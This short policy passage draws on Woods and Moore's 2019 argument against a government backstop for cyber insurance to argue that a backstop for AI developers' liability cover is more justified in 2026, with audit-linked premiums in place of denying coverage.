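Woods and Moore opposed a government backstop for cyber insurance in 2019. Governments had supported terrorism cover after reinsurers withdrew, but cyber insurance had too few willing buyers. They also cited the objection that taxpayers should not pay for companies that neglect basic security. By their reasoning, the case for a backstop is stronger for AI in 2026, because insurers are withdrawing and the largest developers reportedly cannot buy all the cover they need.

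The objection about neglect still applies. A government would do better to charge every developer for coverage, and charge much more to those that fail or refuse an audit, than to deny coverage to those that fail. After a disaster, denying coverage would mostly hurt the victims.
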